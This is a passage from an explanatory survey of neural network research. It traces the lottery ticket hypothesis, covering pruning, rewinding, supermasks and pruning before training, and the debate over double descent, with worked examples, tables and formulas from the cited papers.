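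If a tenth of the weights is enough, it would be cheaper to train only that tenth from the start. Researchers who had tried this with new random weights got lower accuracy than with the full network. Frankle and Carbin tried it with the old starting weights instead:

1. Give a network random starting weights and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
3. Remove the 20% of the remaining weights that are closest to zero.
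4. Reset the surviving weights to their saved starting values.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the network is small enough, then train it once more.

The table shows one round for five weights, with two of them removed.

| Weight | Start | After training | Mask | Ticket's start | Control's start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| B | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
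| D | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.1 | −0.6 |
| E | −0.7 | −0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Pruning keeps weight D, which started near zero but grew during training, and removes weight E, which started large but shrank. The ticket resets the surviving weights to their starting values, so it benefits from training only through the mask. The control uses the same mask with new random values. If the ticket does better than the control, the starting values must matter, and not only the pattern of connections.

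Removing 20% of the remaining weights per round leaves 51% after three rounds, 21% after seven and 3.5% after fifteen. Finding a very small ticket therefore requires training the network more than fifteen times.

### The hypothesis and its evidence

Suppose a network with starting weights θ₀ reaches test accuracy a after j training steps. The hypothesis is that there is a mask m, keeping far fewer weights, for which the network that starts from m ⊙ θ₀ reaches accuracy a′ after j′ steps, with

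a′ ≥ a and j′ ≤ j

Here m ⊙ θ₀ means each starting weight multiplied by its entry in the mask. Frankle and Carbin called such a subnetwork a winning ticket. They counted steps up to the point of lowest loss on held-out examples, where an engineer would stop training.

Their MNIST network had two hidden layers and 266,000 weights. Tickets with 21% of the weights reached the stopping point 38% sooner than the full network, and tickets with 13.5% were about 0.3 percentage points more accurate. At 3.6%, or roughly 9,600 weights, they did no better than the full network. The controls began to lose accuracy at about 21% of the weights, where the tickets learned 2.5 times as fast and were half a percentage point more accurate.

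On CIFAR-10, Frankle and Carbin used three small networks, with two, four and six convolutional layers. The best tickets were 3.3 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than the full networks and learned up to 3.5 times as fast. The controls learned more slowly the more they were pruned. But in two of the three networks, the controls' accuracy held steady or improved at first, so the pattern of connections may help by itself when pruning is moderate.

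Further tests on the MNIST network ruled out some simple explanations for the tickets' advantage. The overall distribution of their starting values didn't explain it, because new values drawn from that distribution did little better than ordinary random ones. Large starting weights weren't enough either, because when Frankle and Carbin removed the smallest weights before any training, the result was worse than the control.

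The tickets' weights moved further during training than the other weights did, which suggests they did not start close to their final values. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the pruning rule keeps weights that end up large and so favors those that grew.

The exact starting values didn't seem to matter much. Tickets still beat the control after Frankle and Carbin added random noise with three times the standard deviation of the original starting weights, which left only about a tenth of the variance coming from the original values. But the noise also made the weights about three times as large as the control's, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the starting values.

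### A conjecture about the whole network

Frankle and Carbin conjectured that SGD "seeks out and trains a well-initialized subnetwork". On this view, large networks are easier to train because they contain more candidate subnetworks. For example, ten weights contain 252 sets of five, while twenty weights contain 15,504.

They labeled this as untested, and it doesn't follow from the hypothesis. Their experiments showed what a small part of the network can do when it trains alone. When the whole network trains together, that part may not account for most of the network's performance, and the other weights may help in ways the experiments can't detect.

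One of their results fits the conjecture. They pruned MNIST networks of different sizes down to the same number of weights, and the tickets from the larger networks were more accurate. But they pointed out that a larger network also has more neurons left after this pruning, so its tickets may simply be able to represent more.

### Rejection, sweeps and an award

The project was Frankle's first publication in machine learning. In *A Retrospective for "Lessons Learned from The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis"*, he recalls running the experiments for the first version on his laptop, beginning with a network of two neurons. He made up several of the later networks because he didn't yet know the standard ones. The preprint reached Reddit, Hacker News and blogs, and researchers emailed him about it. He writes that this attention was good for his career but created "an enormous amount of pre-publication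 pressure".

NeurIPS rejected the lottery ticket paper in 2018. Its reviewers worried that Frankle had hand-picked the hyperparameters, the settings, such as the learning rate, that a researcher chooses before training. Frankle considers this concern particularly valid because he had built his own networks. He submitted a largely similar paper to ICLR with about thirty added pages of hyperparameter sweeps, which are systematic tests of different settings. The sweeps for the MNIST network alone took more than 3,000 training runs. ICLR gave the paper one of its two best paper awards for 2019.

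Frankle concludes both that reviewing is a lottery and that the field rewards rigor. His account supports the second conclusion better, since he describes the sweeps as the key difference between the two versions of the paper. The NeurIPS reviewers had also asked about a real weakness. In the sweeps, tickets appeared under most settings of the small networks, but the pattern did not hold in the convolutional networks at the highest learning rates.

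### The challenge from random starting weights

In *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning* (October 2018), Liu, Sun and colleagues questioned whether a pruned network needs any of the large network's weights. They mostly studied structured pruning, which removes whole neurons or filters (sets of weights that detect one pattern across an image) and leaves an ordinary, smaller network. Frankle and Carbin had used unstructured pruning, which removes individual weights.

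Liu and colleagues took pruned networks and trained them again from new random weights. The retrained networks usually did at least as well as those fine-tuned from the weights they had inherited. For example, they removed half the filters from an 11-layer VGG network, a standard design for images, and tested it on ImageNet. Fine-tuning gave 68.62% accuracy. When they allowed the small network as much computation as the full one had used, training from random weights gave 71.18%, slightly better than the full network's 70.84%. They concluded that pruning is valuable for the shape of the small network it produces rather than for the weights that network inherits.

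This conclusion also depended on the learning rate. *Dynamical Isometry* (2021), a study of structured pruning, found that fine-tuning beats training from random weights if the fine-tuning uses a suitable learning rate schedule.

One day after the October preprint appeared, Vitalab's reading-group note *rethinking pruning* (2018) described it as contradicting the lottery ticket paper. The note summarized the lottery ticket paper by its idea that large networks are more likely to contain good features, which is close to the untested conjecture. The October preprint's abstract doesn't mention lottery tickets. By the March 2019 revision, the abstract included a direct comparison, and Liu and colleagues had narrowed their main claim from all six pruning methods they had studied to the structured ones.

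For the comparison, they pruned individual weights from two networks trained on CIFAR-10, a 16-layer VGG and a 50-layer ResNet. They then retrained the pruned networks, starting from either their original initial weights or new random ones. Each figure is the average test accuracy over five runs.

| Network | Weights removed | Learning rate | Original starting weights | New random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
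| VGG-16 | 80% | 0.01 | 92.75% | 92.07% |
| VGG-16 | 80% | 0.1 | 93.74% | 93.72% |
| VGG-16 | 95% | 0.01 | 92.58% | 91.83% |
| VGG-16 | 95% | 0.1 | 93.18% | 93.05% |
| ResNet-50 | 80% | 0.01 | 90.92% | 89.71% |
| ResNet-50 | 80% | 0.1 | 91.83% | 91.69% |
| ResNet-50 | 95% | 0.01 | 87.76% | 87.20% |
| ResNet-50 | 95% | 0.1 | 88.75% | 88.59% |

At a learning rate of 0.01, the original weights were better than random weights by 0.6 to 1.2 percentage points. At 0.1, the standard rate for such networks, the difference was at most 0.16 points, about as much as results vary between runs. In every case, random weights at the higher rate beat the original weights at the lower one, so raising the learning rate helped more than saving the starting weights.

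Liu and colleagues suggested that with a low learning rate the weights stay close to where they started, so the starting point matters more. They didn't test this. With structured pruning, the original weights gave no advantage at either rate.

The VGG-16 result at the standard learning rate fits the formal statement of the hypothesis but not its name. The smaller network left after removing 80% of the weights could be trained alone to 93.74% accuracy, compared with 93.76% for the full network. But it did just as well from new random weights, so its success did not depend on a lucky start.

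### What Frankle and Carbin had reported themselves

Frankle and Carbin had found the same limit. Frankle recalls scrambling to add a 19-layer VGG when another paper used one, and he added the version that Liu and colleagues had adapted for CIFAR-10. At a learning rate of 0.1, pruning found no winning tickets in this network or in a 20-layer ResNet, and the pruned networks did no better with their original weights than with new ones. At 0.01, the original weights had their usual advantage. The ICLR version of the paper mentions this sensitivity to the learning rate in its introduction and limitations, as Liu and colleagues acknowledged. The two groups agreed on the measurements but not on how much they mattered.

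Frankle and Carbin could recover winning tickets with warmup, raising the learning rate gradually from zero at the start of training. In the VGG, they raised it to 0.1 over the first 10,000 of about 112,000 steps. They then found winning tickets with as little as 1.5% of the weights, and networks pruned to that size did much worse when given new random weights. They proposed that a very overparameterized network can lose many of its weights and still train from any initial values, but that it needs lucky ones once few weights are left. This may be true with warmup, but without it, at a rate of 0.1, the original weights gave no advantage however much they pruned.

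Warmup helped less in the ResNet. It allowed a learning rate of 0.03 but not the standard 0.1, and it took up 20,000 of the 30,000 training steps. The schedule then divided the rate by ten, so the network reached 0.03 only just before the cut and averaged 0.015 during warmup. The best tickets still matched the 90.5% accuracy that the full network reached at the standard rate. Frankle and Carbin couldn't say why warmup was necessary and left the question for later work.

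### Larger networks and harder tasks

All of these ticket experiments used MNIST or CIFAR-10. Frankle and Carbin had left out ImageNet because training a network fifteen or more times on it would have taken too much computation. *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks* (Gale, Elsen and Hooker, February 2019) tested a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet and a Transformer, the design behind today's language models, on English-to-German translation.

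"The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks" reports experiments that gradually removed between 50% and 98% of the individual weights during training, then retrained the sparse networks from the start. Some retraining runs used the original starting weights, and others used new random ones, sometimes with twice as many steps. None performed as well as the networks pruned during training, and the gap grew as more weights were removed. Pruning itself worked well at this scale. The best ResNet with 80% of its weights removed reached 76.52% accuracy, against 76.69% for the full network.

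This was evidence against both sides, at least for unstructured pruning. Neither the original starting weights nor the pattern of connections with random weights was enough. Liu and colleagues had already seen signs of this on ImageNet. With 60% of the individual weights removed, a 50-layer ResNet reached 76.09% accuracy after fine-tuning but only 74.91% when trained from random weights, even with extra training.

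Gale and colleagues thought the harder tasks and larger models were the likely reason they found no tickets, but they didn't vary these separately. They also obtained each mask from a single training run, in which removed weights could return, while Frankle and Carbin reset and retrained the network after every round of pruning and had found that this led to smaller tickets. Their failure to find tickets could therefore be due to scale, the learning rate or the way they chose the mask.

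The hypothesis is hard to refute because it requires only that some suitable mask exists. Even 20 weights allow about a million masks, so nobody can check them all in a network with millions of weights. Experiments can show that a particular search doesn't find a ticket, and by early 2019 they had shown this for the networks and learning rates that engineers used.

The dispute was friendlier than the one over compression, and Gale and colleagues thanked Frankle for comments on their drafts. Researchers responded to the failures in larger networks with rewinding, which resets the surviving weights to their values from early in training instead of from the start. Researchers still search for tickets this way, as *Principled Approximation Methods for Efficient and Scalable Deep Learning* (2025) does in a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet.

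## What remained of the lottery ticket hypothesis, 2019 to 2026

In March 2019, a month after Gale and colleagues reported finding no winning tickets on ImageNet, Frankle and Carbin narrowed their own claim in a paper with two co-authors. Rewinding a pruned network to its weights from shortly after the start of training worked where resetting it to its initial weights had failed. Later experiments explained why, and lucky starting values came to look less and less important. Most of what makes a ticket good comes from the training run that produces its mask.

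### Rewinding to an early step

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, changed one step of the original procedure. After pruning, they rewound the surviving weights to training step k instead of resetting them to step 0. If θₖ stands for the network's weights after k steps, the revised hypothesis is that some mask m and some early step k exist for which the network that starts from m ⊙ θₖ reaches accuracy a′ after j′ more steps, with

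a′ ≥ a and j′ ≤ j − k

As before, a is the full network's accuracy and j is the number of steps it trains for. When k = 0, this is the original hypothesis.

On CIFAR-10 at the standard learning rate, rewinding to step 100 was enough for a 19-layer VGG, and step 500 for a small ResNet. On ImageNet, Frankle and colleagues removed 70% of the weights from ResNet-50 and Inception-v3, and half from the smaller SqueezeNet. All three kept their full accuracy when rewound to a point 3.5% to 6.6% of the way through training. Rewinding also made learning-rate warmup unnecessary. Frankle and colleagues now called their earlier changes to the learning rate brittle and without principled justification.

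### Two copies on a straight line

A few hundred steps matter because of the randomness of SGD, according to Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, first posted in December 2019. They took a network at step k, made two copies, and trained both to the end with the examples in different random orders. Then they mixed the two sets of final weights, θ₁ and θ₂:

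θ(α) = α θ₁ + (1 − α) θ₂

They measured the error of the mixed network for 30 values of α between 0 and 1. They called the network stable if the highest error on this line was less than two percentage points above the average error of the two copies. Two trained networks are linearly mode connected if the line between them has no barrier, meaning no rise in error of two points or more.

The two-weight model from the discussion of flat minima shows how demanding this test is. The solutions (1, 1) and (0.1, 10) both give the correct output, 1, and the loss stays at zero along the curve vw = 1 that joins them. But at the midpoint of the straight line between them, (0.55, 5.5), the output is 3.025. Solutions that are closer together pass the test more easily. Halfway between (1, 1) and (1.25, 0.8), the output is 1.0125.

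Among the full networks, only the small MNIST network was stable from the start. For the others, the error between the two copies rose to the level of random guessing. The table shows when the pruned and full networks became stable, and how much accuracy the pruned networks lost when restarted from their original weights.

| Network and data | Accuracy lost, restarting from step 0 | Pruned network stable from | Full network stable from |
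|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers, MNIST | 0.1 points | the start | the start |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 3.2 points | step 500 (0.8% of training) | step 2,000 (3%) |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 2.8 points | step 1,000 (1.6%) | step 1,000 (1.6%) |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 2.4 points | pass 5 (5.5%) | pass 18 (20%) |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 2.4 points | pass 6 (3.5%) | pass 28 (16%) |

The pruned networks began to match the full networks' accuracy at about the rewinding points where they became stable. With a lower learning rate or warmup, the pruned CIFAR-10 networks were stable from the start and lost at most 0.2 percentage points of accuracy. This accounts for much of the learning-rate dispute, because at a high rate, random differences in the first steps lead copies of the same network to different regions of the loss landscape, and the mask works in only some of those regions.

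The evidence is a correlation across a handful of networks, since Frankle and colleagues didn't vary stability while holding everything else fixed. It is also limited to heavy pruning. In ResNet-20, stability and full accuracy appeared together when 13% to 51% of the weights remained, but not when more than 51% remained.

Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the starting weights contain the winning ticket. In the larger networks, the same starting weights lead to different solutions depending on data order. The rewound weights are not a lucky random initialization either, because after five passes through ImageNet a network has processed 6.4 million images. Frankle and colleagues therefore stopped calling rewound networks "winning tickets" and called them "matching" instead.

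### Relearning the pruned network

In *Gradient Flow in Sparse Neural Networks and How Lottery Tickets Win*, Evci, Ioannou and colleagues (2020) found that a pruned network retrained from rewound weights returns to its earlier solution rather than finding a new one. They pruned 80% of the weights of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, then retrained with the same mask in five runs from rewound weights and five from random ones. The rewound networks ended five times closer to the pruned network than the randomly started ones did. A loss barrier lay on the straight line between the pruned network and the randomly started networks, but not between it and the rewound ones.

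The tickets also made similar predictions. Two tickets disagreed on 8.9% of images, compared with 20.4% for two networks that started from random weights and 16.2% for two networks pruned after separate training runs. Averaging the predictions of several networks usually raises accuracy because they make different mistakes, but averaging five tickets raised it by only 0.54 percentage points, compared with 2.89 for five randomly started networks. The MNIST network showed the same pattern without rewinding, so the similarity isn't just a result of starting from partly trained weights.

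If training a ticket only leads back to the pruned network, engineers might as well keep training the pruned network. Evci and colleagues cite an experiment in which Renda, Frankle and Carbin kept the trained weights after pruning, restarted only the learning rate schedule, and got better results than with rewound weights.

*Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Paul, Chen et al., 2022) examined how a mask made at the end of training can be useful near the beginning. A network with three weights is a point in three-dimensional space, and removing one weight confines it to a plane. In experiments on three ResNets, a round of pruning succeeded when the corresponding plane still crossed the low-error region around the current solution. Training from the rewound weights then led back into that region. When pruning failed, a barrier of higher error separated the new solution from the previous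 one. The mask therefore identifies weights that can be removed while still allowing training to return to a low-error region it has already found.

This also explains why the original method removes only a fifth of the weights at a time. Removing many at once moves the network too far from the low-error region, and the sharper the minimum, the fewer weights the method can remove in one round. Retraining after each round produces a new set of small weights to remove. Over many rounds the solution can drift far. On ImageNet, each successful solution was linearly connected to the next, but a barrier separated the earliest from the last.

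### Signs and supermasks

Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, tested which properties of the starting values matter, using the same small networks as Frankle and Carbin. They gave the surviving weights new random values, shuffled the old values within each layer, or set them all to the same size. Tickets did worse after each change unless every weight kept its original sign (positive or negative). With the signs kept, they did about as well as before, so only the signs of the starting values mattered in these networks.

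Zhou and colleagues also found that setting the pruned weights to zero has some of the same effect as training. In the five-weight example in the previous section, training had moved the two pruned weights toward zero, from −0.2 to −0.1 and from −0.7 to −0.05, and pruning moved them the rest of the way. When they froze pruned weights at their starting values instead, accuracy usually fell. When they set to zero only the pruned weights that had been shrinking, the networks did as well as the original tickets or better.

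If masking is a form of training, a mask alone should improve an untrained network. A mask from the original pruning rule raised an untrained network's accuracy on MNIST from about 10% to nearly 40%. A mask that kept weights that were large after training and hadn't changed sign reached 80%. With every surviving weight set to the same magnitude, accuracy reached 86% on MNIST and 41% on CIFAR-10. Zhou and colleagues called such masks supermasks. They then used SGD to train the mask itself without changing the weights, and reached 98.0% on MNIST, compared with 97.7% for ordinary training.

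These networks are untrained only in the sense that their weights never change. The mask comes from a trained network or from SGD, and the MNIST mask has 266,000 binary entries, so it can contain a lot of information about the data.

The result about signs didn't carry over directly to larger networks. Frankle and others found in 2020 that copying only the signs of a pruned network's weights worked worse than copying their sizes too, according to *Find a Winning Sign* (Oh, Baik and Lee, 2025). Oh and colleagues traced the failure to normalization layers, which rescale a network's activations using a few learned numbers. Resetting those numbers ruined the transfer, so they developed a training method that makes the network less sensitive to them.

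Researchers then applied the mask and signs from a trained network to new random weights. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 reached 74.65% accuracy with 27% of its weights and 73.65% with 14%, compared with 75.26% for the full network. With signs from ordinary training, the two smaller networks reached 73.20% and 71.94%, respectively.

This almost reverses the original hypothesis. Frankle and Carbin's tickets needed their own starting values, while these tickets work with any random values as long as the signs come from a trained network, so the useful information again comes from training.

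### Good networks inside random ones

Supermasks led to a stronger conjecture, that a large enough random network contains a subnetwork that performs well with untrained weights. *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2020) proved a version of it for ReLU networks. For any target network with bounded weights, a random network twice as deep and sufficiently wide almost certainly contains a subnetwork whose output is within a chosen error ε of the target's on every input. The subnetwork needs only a constant factor more weights than the target.

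The proof relies on the fact that a large enough set of random weights almost certainly includes one close to a given target. Suppose the target weight is 0.37 and an error of 0.01 is acceptable. A random number between −1 and 1 has a 1% chance of being close enough, so 500 of them have an over 99% chance of including at least one that is. The mask keeps that one and removes the rest. The actual construction multiplies two random weights in consecutive layers, which is why the random network has to be twice as deep.

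It also makes the random network very wide, but two papers from later in 2020 reduced the width. *Logarithmic Pruning is All You Need* (Orseau, Hutter and Rivasplata, 2020) showed that the number of random neurons per target weight needs to grow only logarithmically in every quantity except depth. *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum* (2020) also reached a logarithmic bound, by approximating each target weight with a sum of several random weights. Ten random numbers have 1,023 different sums, and each extra number roughly doubles that count. Ten times the precision therefore takes only three or four more numbers, instead of ten times as many.

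These theorems don't settle the dispute over tickets, despite the title of Malach and colleagues' paper. They compare the subnetwork with a smaller target network, not with the trained large network, and they don't describe what SGD does. Malach and colleagues also showed that, under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can always find the best subnetwork, so even when a random network contains a good subnetwork, we may not be able to find it efficiently.

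### Pruning before training

The main practical hope behind the hypothesis was to train networks with less compute, which requires finding a ticket without first training the full network. *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* (Frankle, Dziugaite et al., 2020) tested three methods designed to do this. SNIP keeps the weights with the largest estimated effect on the loss, GraSP is meant to preserve the size of the gradient, and SynFlow scores the paths through the network without using any data. For comparison, the paper also tested removing the smallest starting weights.

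All four methods for pruning before training generally beat random pruning, but none equaled pruning after training. A VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 kept its full accuracy with up to 93.1% of its weights removed after training. When weights were removed before training, the limit was 59% with SNIP and SynFlow and 20% with random pruning. On ResNet-20 and ResNet-50, none of the four methods kept full accuracy at any pruning level where random pruning lost accuracy.

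Frankle and colleagues then shuffled each mask within its layers, and separately gave the surviving weights new random values. Neither change reduced accuracy. With GraSP, even keeping the weights it rated worst made no difference to accuracy. The methods had therefore found useful proportions of weights to remove from each layer, but not which weights to keep. When researchers prune after training, shuffling the mask or giving the surviving weights new random values does reduce accuracy.

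SNIP, SynFlow and the removal of small weights all became more accurate and more sensitive to shuffling when applied later in training. But in ResNet-20, the smallest weights had to be removed as late as step 25,000 to match a ticket that was rewound to step 1,000 and used a mask from the end of training. These results suggest that the information in a good mask mostly develops during training and isn't already visible in the starting weights, though they don't rule out a better method.

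### Tickets in a toy model

In *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, Bebchuk and Shavit (2026) found something like a lucky start in networks small enough to interpret. They trained the networks to answer "yes" if all four inputs in at least one of several groups are on. Because they designed the task, they could convert the weights into a table of how each neuron responds to each input. A neuron that detects a group has four positive entries for it, while a neuron that counts against "yes" has one positive and three negative. They called these patterns codes, and defined a ticket as a set of neuron-group pairs in the table where a code can form.

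They compared 32-neuron layers, each keeping 256 of its 512 weights. Accuracy was 73.6% with a random mask and 76.7% with a mask from a trained network and the original starting weights, close to the full layer's 77.1%. Before training, about 37% of places were close to a code under either mask, meaning that at most one of the four entries was wrong. But among the places where a code eventually formed, 69% were already close with the trained network's mask, compared with 55% with the random one.

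The starting weights contain partly formed codes. Training completes some of them and drops others, and it drops them more often on neurons crowded with competing candidates. The retrained network often built the same code on a different neuron, so a ticket in this model doesn't correspond to a fixed set of parts. Some of the head start is a selection effect, because a mask from a trained network favors weights that began in a useful direction. Bebchuk and Shavit limit their claim to small networks that compute logical formulas, and say it is unknown whether the idea extends to larger models.

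### The verdict on the hypothesis

The original observation is sound for small image networks, and Frankle described it that way in his 2019 retrospective. The rewound version holds much more widely, including for standard networks on ImageNet. In his doctoral thesis, Frankle claims only that typical vision networks contain trainable subnetworks "from an early point in training". That is a real discovery, since researchers had believed that such sparse networks couldn't train to full accuracy from so early. But "early" has no fixed limit, and the claim becomes easier to satisfy the later that point is allowed to be.

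The idea that winning tickets succeed because of lucky starting weights has mostly failed. In larger networks, those weights don't determine where training ends, and a good pruning mask depends on information from a finished training run. Frankle and Carbin also made a broader conjecture, that SGD trains a well-initialized subnetwork inside the full one. The toy model gives this some support, but it is still untested in networks of practical size.

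The expected savings in training compute haven't been achieved. Methods that rearrange a network's connections during training don't need a ticket, but Evci and colleagues note that RigL, a leading one, needs five times the usual number of steps to match a full network. Tickets found on one image task can work on others, so one search can serve several tasks, but ordinary pretrained networks can also be reused this way.

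Frankle told Scallan in an interview for *Embracing empiricism* (2026) that his original method was impractical for real applications because it requires so much training. He added that current chips are built for full blocks of numbers and gain little when scattered numbers are removed. He now tells people who send him papers on the subject to find something more relevant. He said of efforts to find tickets with less computation, "I don't think this is a problem worth working on today."

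## Double descent and the argument over what it shows, 2018 to 2026

The classical account is that a model with enough parameters to fit its training data exactly should do badly on new data. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues reported in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018) that this holds only around the size at which an exact fit first becomes possible. As the model grows further, its test error falls again, often below its earlier minimum. They named this pattern double descent. Within a year, other researchers had derived it exactly for linear regression and found it in standard deep networks. The pattern is well established, but researchers have disagreed about whether it contradicts classical statistics.

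### A curve that falls twice

The classical account rests on a formula for the expected squared error on a new example:

error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias here is the error of the average prediction over many training sets, and variance is the scatter around that average. Noise is the part of the outcome that no model could predict. Because of the tradeoff between bias and variance, test error should fall and then rise in a U-shaped curve as a model gains parameters. Belkin and colleagues quote a standard textbook's warning that a model with zero training error will typically generalize poorly.

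They extended the curve past the interpolation threshold, the smallest size at which a model can fit its training data exactly. Their clearest example used 10,000 MNIST digits and a simple two-layer network. The first layer is fixed and computes random wave-like functions of the image, called features, so training only chooses a coefficient for each feature. With few features, test error followed the U. With 10,000 features, one for each training image, the model fitted the training digits but was useless on new ones. With more features, test error fell sharply, to below that of the best small model.

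Ordinary networks with one hidden layer behaved similarly. On 4,000 MNIST digits in ten classes, the threshold came at about 40,000 weights, one for each pairing of example and class. A network with about 50 hidden neurons has that many. Small networks gave erratic results, so below the threshold Belkin and colleagues started each network from the weights of a smaller trained one, while above it they used random starting weights. The training procedure therefore changed at the point where the curve turns. But they also ran the experiment with random starting weights throughout, and double descent was still visible, with more scatter.

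Their explanation is that a larger model can represent more of the functions that fit the data, including smoother ones with smaller coefficients, and that training tends to find those. In a demonstration with ten data points, they fitted one curve with 40 random ReLU features and another with 4,000. Both passed through all ten points, but the second was smoother, and the overall size of its coefficients, after scaling, was 159, compared with 695 for the first.

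By their count, ImageNet's million images and thousand classes would put the threshold at about a billion weights, more than many ImageNet networks had, so they concluded that the classical U-shaped curve was the better guide for those networks. But Zhang and colleagues had already trained an Inception network with far fewer weights to fit nearly all of its random ImageNet labels, so the number of weights is a poor guide to where the threshold lies.

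### Width, training time and data

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues tested the idea in *Deep Double Descent* (2019) on networks that engineers used at the time. They varied the width of Transformers trained on translation and of two image networks, an 18-layer ResNet and a five-layer convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They trained most of the image networks for thousands of passes through the data and often deliberately mislabeled some of the training images, usually 10% to 20%.

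With wrong labels in the training set, test error rose to a clear peak as the networks became wide enough to fit that set, then fell. With clean labels, test error only plateaued for the ResNets on CIFAR-10, but it still peaked on CIFAR-100 and in translation. Data augmentation makes the training set harder to fit, so networks had to be wider to fit it, and the peak moved toward wider networks too.

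Double descent can also occur while a single network trains. If the network is large enough, its test error may fall, rise as it begins to fit the wrong labels, and fall again. In networks that could only just fit the data, test error fell and then rose, so they did best when training stopped early. None of the runs with clean labels showed double descent over training time, so it has less support than double descent over network width.

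More data can also hurt, because a larger training set takes a larger network to fit. A network well past the threshold for a small dataset may be at the threshold for a larger one. For some Transformer sizes, training on 18,000 sentence pairs gave worse translations than training on 4,000. In convolutional networks near the threshold, four times as much data made no difference. Nakkiran and colleagues never saw more data hurt when they stopped training at the best moment. Early stopping also usually removed the peak in test error as width increased, though not for ResNets on CIFAR-100 with clean labels.

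To cover all three forms, they defined the effective model complexity of a training procedure as

the largest number of examples n on which its average training error is close to zero

"Deep Double Descent" (2019) defines a training procedure's effective model complexity as the largest number of examples on which it reaches, on average, near-zero training error. This number depends on the network, the labels and the length of training. The paper hypothesizes that making a procedure more complex lowers test error when this number is well below or well above the actual number of training examples, and may raise or lower it when the two are close. The hypothesis correctly predicts that data augmentation, label noise and longer training will move the peak in test error. But the paper gives no principled rule for how close to zero the training error must be, or for how wide the critical region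 is, where the two numbers are close. Since any result is allowed inside that region, the hypothesis is hard to refute until someone fixes the region's boundaries.

### Why the error peaks in linear regression

A linear model predicts an outcome by multiplying each feature by a coefficient and adding up the products. If there are more features than examples, many sets of coefficients fit the data exactly. The usual choice is the minimum-norm solution, which has the smallest sum of squared coefficients. In *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) note that gradient descent reaches this solution if every coefficient starts at zero and the steps are small enough.

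Two training examples can show what goes wrong at the threshold. Suppose their features are (1, 1) and (1, 1.1), and the outcome always equals the first feature, so the right coefficients are 1 and 0. Both outcomes should be 1, but someone measures the second as 1.1. Now suppose there is also a third, irrelevant feature, which is 1 for the first example and −1 for the second.

| | Coefficients, correct outcomes | Coefficients, one outcome off by 0.1 |
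|---|---|---|
| Two features | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Three features | 0.48, 0.50, 0.02 | 0.50, 0.52, −0.02 |

With two features, only one solution fits. Because the examples are nearly identical, fitting a small difference in outcome requires a large change in the coefficients, and an error of 0.1 moves them by 1. With three features, the third can also account for the difference, and the same error moves no coefficient by more than 0.05. But the minimum-norm solution is biased, because it gives the first two features almost equal coefficients even when the outcomes are correct.

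Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, calculated these effects exactly for features that are independent and follow a standard bell curve. With n examples, p features and noise of variance σ², the variance term is

σ² × p / (n − p − 1) if p is at most n − 2

σ² × n / (p − n − 1) if p is at least n + 2

and it is infinite in between. If the model includes every relevant feature, the bias term is zero below the threshold. Above it, the term is

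r² × (1 − n/p)

where r² is the sum of the squared true coefficients. The fitted coefficients can take only n independent directions out of p, so the model misses a growing share of the signal. The table uses n = 100, σ² = 1 and r² = 4, and leaves out the noise in the new outcome itself.

| Features p | Variance | Bias² | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 100 | infinite | 0 | infinite |
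| 110 | 11 | 0.4 | 11.5 |
| 200 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 3.6 | 3.7 |

Variance explodes at the threshold, then falls almost to zero because larger models can spread their response to the noise over more coefficients. Total error, however, is lowest for small models, and at 1,000 features it is barely below the 4 that always predicting zero would give. Hastie and colleagues showed that, for such features, the lowest error is always on the classical side of the threshold if the model contains every relevant feature.

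Large models can predict better than small ones when the small ones leave out features that carry some of the signal. In the exact formula, the signal in missing features adds to the noise, which may be why deep networks can show a peak in test error even when their labels are clean. Belkin, Hsu and Xu plotted one case with 40 training examples and 100 features that each carry a little of the signal. Their formula gives an expected squared error of 1.04 with no features, 1.7 with 20 randomly chosen ones, 26 with 38, and 0.67 with all 100. The largest model is the best, although the curve has no first descent. But if the most useful features are added first, the best model again has no more features than training examples.

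Hastie and colleagues also studied features that are all noisy measurements of a few hidden quantities. Each added feature then gives more information about those quantities, so the error can keep falling no matter how many are added. They consider this setup the closest match to neural networks.

It is less certain how far this explains deep networks. The formulas assume that the features are fixed. This is nearly true of a very wide network whose weights hardly move during training, which behaves almost like a linear model with random features, but most networks learn their features. *On the Role of Optimization in Double Descent* (2021) traces the peak in linear models to the direction in which the training features vary least, as in the two nearly identical examples, and warns that the amount of variation in that direction may not follow model size in neural networks. Nakkiran and colleagues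 believed that similar mechanisms were at work but called a full explanation an open question. They found that averaging the predictions of several networks helped most near the peak, as it should if the cause is variance.

### Tuned regularization and the peak

All of these linear models fit their data as closely as they can. Ridge regression instead minimizes

sum of squared errors + λ × sum of squared coefficients

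where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, proved that, for independent bell-curve features, the best penalty is λ = pσ²/r², and that with this penalty more data never hurts. With 100 features and the same noise and signal as before, λ is 25. The last column is approximate, calculated from the large-sample limit.

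| Training examples | Error, no penalty | Error, best penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| 90 | 10.4 | 1.7 |
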